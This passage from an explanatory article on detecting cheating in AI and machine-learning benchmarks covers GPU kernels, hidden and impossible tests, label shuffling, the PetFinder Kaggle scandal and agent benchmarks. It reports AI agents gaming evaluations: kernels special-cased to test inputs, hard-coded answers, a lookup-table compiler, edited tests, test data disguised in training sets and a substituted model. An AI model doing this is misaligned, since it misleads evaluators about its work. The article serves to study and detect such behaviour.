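for right, wrong in ((relu, unchanged), (hardtanh, unchanged),
                     (rms_norm, no_constant)):
    print(right.__name__, [np.allclose(right(m * x), wrong(m * x),
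          rtol=1e-3, atol=1e-3) for m in (1, 3, 0.01, -1)])
```

All three programs pass when the inputs are multiplied by 1, and each fails exactly one of the other tests. The fake ReLU fails on negative numbers. The fake `hardtanh`, which should limit every number to between −1 and 1, fails only when the values are three times as large. The last program leaves out a constant of 0.00001, which matters only when the inputs are tiny.

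In the real tests, negation caught the most failures. But a failure isn't always a sign of cheating. One GPT-5.5 kernel failed because of a bug that an honest programmer could easily write. It computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, a well-known formula that loses accuracy when the two numbers are nearly equal. Its errors were below 0.0001 on the original values but reached 0.236 with the multiplier of 3.

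### Why the shapes stay the same

Zhang and colleagues keep the shapes fixed, as the original KernelBench does, so that kernels can specialise for them. In one task with 64 channels, GPT-5.5 wrote a loop that runs 64 times. Because this number is fixed at compile time, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in the GPU's fastest memory. The kernel was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch, and a version that handled any number of channels would have lost much of that advantage.

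Changing the shape also wouldn't have caught the fake ReLU, which switched to its genuine kernel for any unfamiliar size.

### Hidden tests and a fairer reference

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models, taking five answers from each model per task and keeping the fastest correct one. GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch under KernelBench's usual method but 0.88 times as fast under the new method, where no other model did better.

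Most of this drop came from a change to the PyTorch reference, which had been using FP32 for matrix multiplication. Switching to the much faster TF32 format takes one line of code, so a submission that only called cuBLAS with TF32 on could appear several times faster than the reference without containing any new kernel. Zhang and colleagues switched TF32 on in the reference too. This doesn't detect the library call, but it removes the apparent speedup.

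The two corrections mattered for different tasks. These are GPT-5.5's average speedups:

| Tasks | Original method | With one correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (level 1) | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden tests) | 0.90 |
| Short sequences (level 2) | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 reference) | 0.85 |

On level 2, the hidden tests lowered the average by only another 3% after the reference had changed. They had more effect on level 1, where many tasks are simple functions like ReLU. These averages are geometric means, so one extreme result in 100 tasks can matter. The fake ReLU's result of 374 alone raised the level 1 average by about 6%, because the hundredth root of 374 is 1.06.

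On 53 of the 250 tasks, the new reference halved at least one model's speedup and the hidden tests changed nothing. The hidden tests rejected a previously accepted kernel on 29 others, and both corrections had an effect on 6. The 29 tasks include unintentional bugs like the inaccurate variance, so their count doesn't measure how often models cheated.

An average below 1 also doesn't rule out the models writing useful kernels. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 reference on 53% of tasks. In BF16, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's level 2 kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed.

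### Errors that survive a change of scale

Multiplying random inputs by a constant can't expose some mistakes, because the inputs are still random. An audit of the fast kernels that had passed all four tests found a mistake in one for hinge loss, a training penalty that compares a grid of predictions with a list of targets. The reference uses one target for each column, but the kernel used one for each row. The rows and columns of random data are statistically similar, so the average penalty came out almost the same.

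A small structured example exposes the error. Suppose both rows of the grid are (1, −1) and the targets are also (1, −1). Every prediction matches its column's target, so the correct penalty is 0, but the kernel would return 1.

Another flagged kernel computed running products along rows of 32,768 numbers. It stopped once the product was small enough to round to zero, and left zeros in the rest of the row. With numbers between 0 and 1, that happens after roughly a hundred steps. The kernel is correct for any finite input, because zero times a finite number is zero, but its speedup of 4.3 depends on the test values. Timing it on numbers close to 1 would reveal this, but Zhang and colleagues time every kernel on the original values and use the other three versions only to check correctness.

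The multipliers are fixed and public, so a model could learn to handle those four cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a language model read each kernel and design inputs to break it.

### Hard-coded answers in programming tasks

In programming tasks, agents can often see the tests. That helps them find bugs, but it also lets them copy the expected answers into their code. Evaluators usually guard against this by keeping some tests hidden.

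*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. It held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agent read, edit and run the rest. It classed nine problems as ambiguous because their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Number of solutions | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
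|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The models rarely hard-coded answers when an honest solution could pass, but often did when an honest solution might fail. Nine problems are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and all three models are now old.

A *heuristic* solution works for many inputs without solving the problem in general. For example, it might try every possibility for small inputs and return 0 for large ones because 0 is usually right. Three of Claude's heuristics passed every test, including the hidden ones. The hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so a lucky guess that passed the visible tests tended to pass the hidden ones too.

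Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were heuristics, and four were honest failures. Of the honest failures, three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Each failed only one hidden test, so the number of hidden tests failed is a useful clue to whether a solution is honest.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on 30 larger projects, such as a database or an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. A reference program passes both sets, so the hidden tests are not simply wrong.

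The most extreme case was a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up each program's output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected programs by their score on the visible tests, so it kept the table.

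Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap", but this name is too strong. One database passed 100% of visible tests and 35% of hidden ones because its features worked separately but failed when combined. They report that deliberate exploits were rare and failures like this much more common. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is more careful, noting that a failure on hidden tests "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". It counts a solution as a hack only if a monitor also finds copied test values or a trivial program that returns fixed answers.

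*TestJack* (2026) instructs auditors to look for conditions that match the exact test inputs, then change those inputs slightly. If a program contains `if n == 17: return 4`, the auditor can try 16 and 18. A program that stores answers often gets nearby inputs wrong, while one with a sensible special case, such as handling an empty list, should still get them right.

### Impossible tasks

Hidden tests leave room for doubt because an honest program can fail them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, reversed the design by giving agents tests that an honest program can't pass. They changed existing programming tasks in two ways:

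- **One-off.** One test expects a wrong answer. If a function should return 4 for the input 2, the test demands 5.
- **Conflicting.** The correct test stays, and a second test demands a different answer for the same input.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to change the tests. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, they removed any changed test that the known correct solution could still pass. They told agents to follow the written specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

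GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Some agents passed by writing special code for the test input, while others edited the tests, created objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted calls so that the same input gave different outputs. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases, while Anthropic's mostly edited the tests.

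An evaluator can distinguish these methods by restoring the original tests before scoring. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) does this for 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. A program that still passes the contradictory test probably contains a special case for it.

The rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench version, letting the model stop and ask for human help reduced it from 54% to 9%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found a similar effect with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On an impossible task, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

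Training also affects how often a model hacks. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacks, and its hacking rate on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%.

These experiments measure how often an agent cheats when it can see a bad test. They don't show whether a particular finished program contains stored answers. To check for them, an evaluator could publish a few practice problems with deliberately wrong answers. A solver that computes its answers will disagree with the published ones, while a solver that copied them will repeat the mistakes. This check wouldn't be fair to a model that is supposed to learn from the published answers, because it could learn the errors without cheating.

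A clean result on a small set is also weaker than it looks. If a system passes none of $n$ impossible tasks, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this formula to repeated AI runs and finds that five clean runs show only that the rate is below 45%, and that 29 are needed to show it is below 10%. In Vaid's study, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate cheat successfully, which puts the upper limit at about 3.5% for similar tasks and instructions only.

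### The gap between public and fresh cases

The most direct way to test a general solver is to run it on *fresh instances*, cases that the evaluator creates or reveals only after the submission is final. The evaluator then compares the results with those on the public cases. The Konwinski Prize used new bug reports as fresh instances.

Suppose a submission solves 92 of 100 public cases and 70 of 100 fresh ones. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of cases and $p$ the success rate over all 200 cases, the two-proportion test gives

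$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.70}{\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19 \times 0.02}} \approx 4.0$$

If the submission were equally likely to solve a case from either set, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 12 to 32 percentage points. With 50 cases in each set and the same success rates, $z$ would be 2.8.

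So the gap is almost certainly real, but the calculation doesn't identify its cause. The submission may contain stored answers, its developers may have tuned it on the public cases without storing answers, or the fresh cases may be harder.

If stored answers are the cause, there are probably about 22 for every 100 public cases, since a solver that can solve 70% of the cases without them needs only that many more to reach 92%. A submission like this is much harder to spot than the C compiler, which had no other way to produce answers and scored zero.

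### How honest models do on close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an honest solver does equally well on close variants of a problem, as one might expect. It used 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

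The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, their average score fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop comes from the stricter scoring, because one mistake in 16 answers fails the family. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would pass.

For the 12 best models, the rates of answering a question correctly four times in a row differed by at most 4.5 percentage points between the original questions and their variants. A wrong answer to one variant is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but a gap of 22 points over many well-matched variants would be unusual for a model that hadn't memorised answers. These models could not have been tuned on the originals, so a submission that could have been might show a somewhat larger gap without memorisation.

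Individual variants can be much harder than they look. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that variant and only 11 on the other three questions combined. Human reviewers had found nothing wrong with it. An evaluator who tested only one model would have seen it solve the original and fail a close variant, as if it had memorised the answer.

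Variants from the same family also aren't independent. Kelly and colleagues measured correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between failures within a family. If the 100 public cases and the 100 fresh ones each came in families of four with correlations like these, the $z$ of 4.0 would fall to between 3.1 and 3.5. This is still strong evidence of a gap, but an evaluator with fewer families and more variants in each could easily overestimate the strength of the result.

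### Control systems and matched difficulty

Running a control system on both sets shows whether the fresh cases are harder. As with scrambling, the evaluator subtracts the control's drop from the submission's. These invented results are for 100 cases of each kind:

| Control's public score | Control's fresh score | Submission's excess drop | $z$ for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 87 | 21 points | 3.0 |
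| 88 | 80 | 14 points | 1.9 |

In the second row, the fresh cases are probably harder, and the evidence against the submission is much weaker than the original $z$ of 4.0 suggested. The control's scores are also estimates, which adds uncertainty. Averaging several controls reduces this added uncertainty.

The best control is a system finished before the public cases came out, because it can't contain their answers. A newer control may have been trained on those cases, which would increase its drop on the fresh ones and make a cheating submission look normal. The control's public score should also be similar to the submission's, because a system that solves only 20% of the public cases can't lose 22 percentage points, however hard the fresh ones are.

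The evaluator can also match the difficulty of the two sets in advance. Kelly and colleagues did this when they chose which fifth of their questions to publish. They used the results of 26 model configurations to estimate each question's difficulty and how well it separated strong models from weak ones. They then published questions from every level of difficulty within each category and kept the remaining 108 families private. The models ranked almost the same on the public part as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.97.

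Within each level, however, the public questions were chosen for how well they separated strong models from weak ones, so they aren't a random sample. A better way to measure a gap would be to write all 200 cases first, group them by difficulty, and publish a random half of each group. Any remaining difference in difficulty would then be due to chance, which the $z$ calculation already allows for. The private half must stay secret until the submission is final, and if the entrant sees the cases afterwards, an evaluator can't reuse them for this purpose.

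## Telling a learned predictor from a lookup table

Every trained model keeps some information about its training examples, so no sharp line separates a learned predictor from a lookup table. Three designs mark out the range:

- **Exact table.** The program can answer only the inputs it has stored.
- **Nearest-neighbour retrieval.** The program finds the stored example most similar to the new input and returns its answer. This works well when similar inputs have similar answers.
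- **Neural network.** Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. The same weights can hold a general rule and also the answers to particular examples that don't fit the rule.

Nearest-neighbour classification is a standard machine-learning method that relies on retrieval, so retrieval isn't cheating in itself. An entrant who uses it can truthfully say that the program predicts from the training data. Retrieval becomes a substitution only if the artifact claim excludes it, for example if the entrant claimed that the model works on inputs unlike any in the training set. Hardly any claim allows a program to store the test answers. An evaluator therefore has to check both whether a program stores answers and whether they come from the training data or the test set.

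### The PetFinder.my contest

In early 2019, Kaggle hosted a contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian animal-welfare site. Entrants had to predict from a pet's profile how quickly someone would adopt it, on a five-class scale. The site wanted to turn the best programs into tools to help shelters write better profiles. A team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000.

Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had obtained the answers for the test pets, probably by scraping Kaggle or PetFinder.my. DataRobot, a machine-learning company, explains that the team encoded them in what looked like a random identifier for each row. The identifiers were part of an outside dataset that the team used in its entry. The program decoded the answers through layers of functions with dull names such as `get_dict` and `process`.

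The entry used a stored answer for only about one pet in ten and predicted the rest. PetFinder.my's founder, Andy Koh, wrote that the team did this to keep its score "realistic". Without the stored answers, the entry would have scored 0.4275 and finished in about 100th place.

Vice reports a winning score of 0.912, which is probably a mistake because it doesn't fit the other figures. The contest used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Correcting a random tenth of the predictions removes about a tenth of the error, which would raise a score of 0.4275 only to about 0.49. Reaching 0.912 would have required correcting about 85% of the predictions, and that score would have looked unrealistic in a contest where 0.4275 was good enough for 100th place.

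Benjamin Minixhofer, who had finished sixth, found the cheat nine months after the contest. He had volunteered to help PetFinder.my build the winning programs into its website, which meant working through the code in detail. In January 2020, Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned one of its members. The rules had required an open-source licence but not publication, and Minixhofer called on Kaggle to make all solutions public. That would have given more people the chance to find the cheat, although the code was hard to follow and people rarely read a rival's program as closely as they would if they had to make it run.

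### How little space the answers need

A limit on the size of the entry could not have prevented this. For 4,000 test pets and five possible answers, the whole table takes

$$4000 \times \log_2 5 \approx 9{,}288 \text{ bits} \approx 1.2 \text{ kilobytes}$$

The full set of answers takes up about as much space as 200 words of plain text, and a tenth of them would fit in 116 bytes. If the order of the pets might change, the program also needs a way to identify each pet, and a 32-bit code for each one adds 16 kilobytes. Any size limit low enough to exclude such a table would also exclude most useful models. Rerunning the entry offline doesn't help either, because the table is included in the entry's files.

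An entrant can also train the answers into a network's weights, where nobody who opened the file would recognise them. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a network can hold by training language models on random strings. These contain no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. If a model gives a string the probability $p$, a compression program can use the model to store that string in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. For example, if the trained model gives a random 100-bit string a probability of 1/8, the string takes about 3 bits to store, so the model must hold the other 97.

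Ordinary text does contain patterns, so Morris and colleagues subtract what a model could know without having seen the example:

$$\text{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat{\theta})$$

$H$ is the number of bits it takes to store the example $x$, $\hat{\theta}$ is the model under test, and $\theta$ is a reference model that has learned the general pattern. If the reference model can do arithmetic, a correct sum in the training data adds almost nothing to the total. For the same reason, a model can reproduce a training example word for word without having memorised it.

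By this measure, GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for small Transformers trained on random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of an existing model, and treats this as a lower bound.

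The disagreement makes little difference to an evaluator. At 3.6 bits per parameter, about 2,600 parameters could hold all 4,000 PetFinder answers, and at 0.78 bits, about 12,000 could. Both parameter counts are extrapolations, since the smallest model that Morris and colleagues measured had 80,000 parameters, but even that model would have more than enough capacity at either rate.

Capacity is better evidence that a model has learned than that it has memorised. The answers to a million training examples with ten equally common classes contain about 3.3 million bits. A model with 100,000 parameters can hold perhaps 360,000 bits, so if it gets nearly all the training examples right, it must have found regularities in them. In experiments on text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full, then memorised less and began to generalise.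 But a model that has learned a great deal can still have a small test set stored in its weights.

A finished model that is unusually confident about the test examples may have been trained on them. Morris and colleagues found that this kind of detection gets harder as the training set grows, and they predict that it won't work reliably for the average example in most modern language models. A test set repeated many times during training might still be detectable.

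### Shuffling the training labels

If an evaluator has the whole training pipeline, a simple experiment shows whether its predictions depend on the training answers:

1. Shuffle the answers among the training examples and leave the inputs as they are.
2. Rerun the pipeline from the start, including any preparation of the data.
3. Score the predictions against the true test answers.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the scores.

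Shuffling the training answers removes any relation between them and the inputs. A predictor that learns from the shuffled data does no better than guessing, while a hidden table of test answers works as well as before. Randomising a finished model's weights, as in an earlier section, can't distinguish the two if the table is stored in those weights.

The program below compares an honest learner with a cheat that copies BestPetting's method and has the true answers for a tenth of the test cases. The labels are noisy, so even a perfect learner would be right only 75% of the time.

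```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng()
def make(n):
    x = rng.normal(size=(n, 5))
    return x, np.sign(x[:, 0] + rng.normal(size=n))
x, y = make(2000)
test_x, test_y = make(4000)
stored = rng.random(4000) < 0.1          # cases with a hidden answer
def honest(labels):
    weights = np.linalg.lstsq(x, labels, rcond=None)[0]
    return np.sign(test_x @ weights)
def cheat(labels):
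    return np.where(stored, test_y, honest(labels))
for program in (honest, cheat):
    real = np.mean(program(y) == test_y)
    shuffled = np.mean([np.mean(program(rng.permutation(y)) == test_y)
                        for _ in range(1000)])
    print(program.__name__, round(real, 2), round(shuffled, 2))
```

The honest program scores about 0.75 with the real labels and 0.50 with shuffled ones. The cheat scores about 0.78 and 0.55. The five-percentage-point difference after shuffling is easy to see in an average of 1,000 runs, but a single run probably wouldn't show it, because this learner's score varies by about 10 points from one shuffle to the next. The learner has only five weights, and shuffled labels point them in a random direction, which may happen to be fairly good or fairly bad.

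If 90% of the test cases belong to one class, the baseline for guessing is 90%, because a program that always names that class scores that much without learning anything. A pretrained language model may legitimately beat guessing after training on shuffled labels, because it could already do part of the task. The fair comparison is with the same model before it was trained on those labels.

The shuffled-label experiment misses a leak that the program has to learn to use. Suppose an outside dataset has a column of disguised answers for both the training and test pets, and the entry gives this column to its model as an ordinary input. The model learns from the real labels that the column predicts adoption. Shuffling the labels removes that relationship, so the score falls to the level of guessing, as it would for a model that doesn't use leaked answers. A program could also evade the experiment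 by checking how well it fits the training data and ignoring its lookup table when the fit is suspiciously poor.

### Scrambling identifiers and retraining

A lookup table keyed on identifiers is easy to miss because programs need identifiers anyway and readers tend to ignore them. The evaluator can test for one by replacing each identifier with a new random code and rerunning the submission. The same code is used wherever that identifier appears, so that a pet's profile, for example, still matches its photographs. A legitimate program rarely needs the characters of an arbitrary ID, so its score should hardly change.

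The evaluator should do the same to any outside data that comes with the submission. In BestPetting's entry, this would have destroyed the answers. Scrambling only the contest's own files would have worked only if the program used those identifiers to find the right answer. A program can also recognise a pet by the wording of its description or a few pixels of its photograph, in which case the evaluator has to change those too.

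A model that didn't cheat can also score lower. Sites often number their listings in order, so an ID can reveal when a listing appeared, and the model may have learned a real seasonal pattern from the IDs.

To check where the submitted weights came from, the evaluator runs the submitted training code on the official training data, from the declared starting point, and compares the new model with the submitted one. Suppose three retrained models score 70, 71 and 72, and the submitted model scores 85. An entrant who trained many models and kept the best might gain a point or two from luck, but not 13. Most likely, the submitted weights came from other data or from another program.

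Retraining the entry would not have caught BestPetting if the evaluator had allowed the outside dataset, because the retrained entry would have read the same hidden answers. Excluding all outside data prevents this but also penalises entrants who used such data legitimately. Retraining can also take a lot of compute, though shuffling the labels takes even more because it needs many training runs.

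### Accuracy and distance from the training data

If a program stores training answers instead of test answers, its accuracy should depend on how closely each test case resembles a training example. To test this, the evaluator chooses a similarity measure, finds the nearest training example for each test case, groups the test cases by that similarity, and calculates the accuracy in each group.

The result is hard to interpret without a baseline, because honest models also do worse on unfamiliar cases. A good baseline is a program that simply copies the answer of the nearest training example. These invented results are for a task with five equally common answers:

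| Similarity to nearest training example | Nearest-neighbour baseline | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| 50–80 | 62% | 63% | 84% |
| 20–50 | 35% | 36% | 71% |
| 0–20 | 21% | 20% | 58% |

Both submissions get worse as the cases become less familiar, but only submission B does much better than copying the nearest neighbour's answer. Submission A's errors are worth checking. If it gives the neighbour's answer even when that answer is wrong, it is probably doing retrieval, whatever its architecture.

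This method can't detect stored test answers. A complete table of them is right at every distance, so its accuracy would be a flat line, the same as for perfect generalisation.

Biologists have used the method on *co-folding* models such as AlphaFold3, which predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule, or ligand, attached to it. Drug designers want to know the ligand's pose, meaning its position and shape. The Runs N' Poses benchmark tests the models on structures released after 30 September 2021, the models' training cutoff. The benchmark's paper, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, reports that all four methods it tested are more accurate on structures more similar to the training set. According to IPT's *Co-Folding Models*, accuracy falls almost linearly as the poses become less familiar, to about 20% success for the most novel ones.

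An overall average hides most of this decline. The version of the benchmark described on Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* page has 2,073 structures in eight groups. Only 76 have a similarity below 20, while 1,470 (71%) have a similarity of 50 or more.

Newer models have the same weakness. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, finds it in the published results for PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports these success rates for 90 ligands from the least similar group:

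| Model | Success rate | Successful predictions |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 28.9% | 26 |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25 |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 19 |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 14 |

The top two models differ by a single ligand, so the ranking means little. The more reliable finding is that all four models have low rates. Their rates here would need to be much higher before anyone could say that the models had learned how ligands bind in general.

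The result can depend on the choice of similarity measure. *MIRAGE* (2026) examines how well a co-folding model called Nesso-1 predicts binding strength, not pose. Accuracy depended on how familiar the protein's family was, and after accounting for that, ligand similarity had no significant effect. An evaluator who had measured only ligand similarity would have seen no change in accuracy and missed its dependence on the training data.

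This may also explain some apparent counter-evidence. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports that co-folding can accurately predict poses for ligands unlike those in the training data. Three models placed the ligand's centre within 2.5 ångströms of the correct position in 90% to 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. But every case involved the same enzyme, Mac1, so only the ligand varied. The 2.5-ångström test also checks only that the ligand is in the right area, which is easier than predicting its full pose.

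Falling accuracy is only indirect evidence of memorisation. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that Runs N' Poses measures the true pose's similarity to the training set once per structure. It therefore can't show whether a model's wrong predictions are copies of training poses. The paper instead scores each pose a model generates by its resemblance to the nearest training ligand. This is the same idea as checking whether submission A repeats its neighbour's mistakes.

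### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. It solved 41% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, a program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Sapient attributed the result to a brain-inspired design that combines a slow planning module and a fast working module.

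ARC Prize tested the model on 100 hidden puzzles and examined which of its components mattered (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*). The model scored 32%, which a table of public answers could not have done. The nine-point drop from its score on the public puzzles is on the high side, but ARC Prize would have expected an overfitted model to fall to about 10% or below. With 400 public puzzles and 100 hidden ones, the two-proportion test from the previous section gives a $z$ of about 1.6, so chance alone could explain the drop.

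The experiments on the model's parts gave less flattering results for the original account:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the two-module design with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM, without any tuning |
| Let the model refine its answer once instead of not at all | 13 points higher |
| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, without the other 560 | 31% instead of 41% |

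HRM trains on the worked examples that come with each evaluation puzzle. This isn't leakage, because it never sees the answer to the test grid. But training on the 560 other puzzles adds only 10 points, so most of the score comes from training on the same puzzles the model then has to solve.

Like the small recursive model in an earlier section, HRM depends on puzzle identifiers. When it makes a prediction, it receives the test grid and the puzzle's identifier, but no worked examples. It therefore has to learn during training which rule belongs to each identifier, and it can't handle an identifier it hasn't trained on. To score HRM on the hidden puzzles, ARC Prize had to train it on their worked examples in the same run, which took 9 hours and 16 minutes and cost $148.50.

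HRM's weights hold a rule for each puzzle, which the model learned from examples and can apply to a grid it has never seen. ARC Prize's statement that most of HRM's performance comes from "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks" could therefore wrongly suggest a lookup table. The model does much more than retrieve stored answers, though this still falls well short of solving a new puzzle without training on it first. *How to Train Your HRM* accepts this limit and studies how best to train on the evaluation puzzles, including a version that trains a separate model for each one.

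A model can learn a rule that works on hard puzzles but fails on some easy ones. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM can fail on a puzzle with only one unknown cell, which they attribute to the model not staying at a solution once it has reached one. Very easy cases take little effort to add to any test of a supposed general solver, and they are useful because a program that had learned the procedure would have no trouble with them.

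### Models that AI agents train

Some benchmarks ask an AI agent to train a model, as a machine-learning engineer would. The agent may instead submit answers it already had or a model that somebody else trained.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests. The harness grades only a file of predictions, which doesn't show where they came from. The rules therefore require a model separate from the agent to produce them. This is a sensible precaution, because an early version of GPT-4 could recite several rows of the data from a well-known contest about Titanic survivors.

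To enforce the rules, Chan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' logs and code. It checked whether an agent had written the predictions by hand, asked another language model for help, or tried to reach forbidden files. For one agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, it flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning entries as having predictions written by hand. Human reviewers found that every one of these flags was a false alarm.

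A second tool, Dolos, compared each program with 50 public solutions to the same contest. Dolos ignores the names of variables and functions, splits the code into overlapping runs of 23 symbols, and measures how many runs two programs share. No medal-winning entry exceeded the 60% threshold for review. This method catches copied code but not a borrowed strategy that the agent rewrote in its own code.

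Chan and colleagues also rewrote the contest descriptions to make them harder for an agent to recognise. An agent using GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the new ones. Given the margins of error, the test could have missed a real drop of about two points, or a quarter of the score. The result also applies only to GPT-4o, which is now old. The data files were a weaker point than the descriptions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found that the test files kept Kaggle's original row identifiers and recommended replacing them throughout.

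Newer agents do break rules of this kind. *Praxist* (2026) reports a run of MLE-bench with Claude Opus 4.8 in which five of the 75 tasks had no accepted score after a screen for severe cheating. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an earlier study of 34 machine-learning tasks in which agents exploited the labels of a public evaluation file in 403 runs. An explicit instruction not to use those labels mostly stopped them. Such an agent's public score is meaningless, but the agent may still have trained a real model, and a hidden test set can measure how good that model is.

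*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) collects the trained model itself. Each agent gets a small language model that has had only basic training, 10 hours on one H100 GPU, internet access, and a target benchmark. The agent may not train on the benchmark's test data or submit a different model in place of the one it was given. Another AI agent reads the training code to judge whether either rule was broken, and a run that breaks one gets the original model's score.

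In the extended evaluation, this judge flagged 23 cases of contamination by five agents:

- **Direct copying.** MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and repeated them ten times. With four options per question, the answers amount to only 896 bits.
- **Disguised copying.** Claude Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data and added `_custom` to the names of the functions.
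- **Training to the test.** Kimi K2.5 read the grading criteria for a set of medical conversations and wrote training data to match.
- **Indirect copying.** Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contains problems derived from the test.

The last two are less clear-cut. An agent could use the public dataset without knowing what was in it, and engineers routinely study a model's failures before they write more training data. Rank and colleagues set a strict standard by telling the judge to count unclear overlap as contamination. They acknowledge that the judge can miss contamination or report it where there is none, but they don't report how often.

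Opus 4.6 was the best agent overall and also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and rule-breaking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags.

Kimi K2.5 submitted the one substituted model. After several failed attempts at training, it handed in the finished version of Qwen3-1.7B that the developers had already released, and disclosed this in a code comment. Even without the comment, an evaluator could detect the substitution by comparing the files, because an unmodified copy has exactly the same weights as the published model. If an agent trains the forbidden model a little further first, the files no longer match. But a few hours of training usually change the weights only slightly, so the submitted weights would still be much closer to the released model than to the permitted one.

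Contamination is harder to detect from weights, so retraining is the strongest check. A full run in PostTrainBench costs at most about $30 in GPU time, so an evaluator could afford to remove the suspect data from the best entries' training sets, rerun their training code and see how much of the score remains.

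## Compressors and size-limited models: counting every byte

The answers to a test can fit in about a kilobyte, so a cap on an entry's size seldom keeps them out. Compression contests instead give entrants the test file from the start and let them store any part of it in their programs, but every stored byte adds to the score, and the lowest score wins.

### Counting the decompressor

If a compression contest scores only the size of the compressed file, an entrant can get an unbeatable score by hiding the data in the decompression program. The compressed file can then be empty, because the decompressor writes out its own copy of the data. The remedy is to score the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor.

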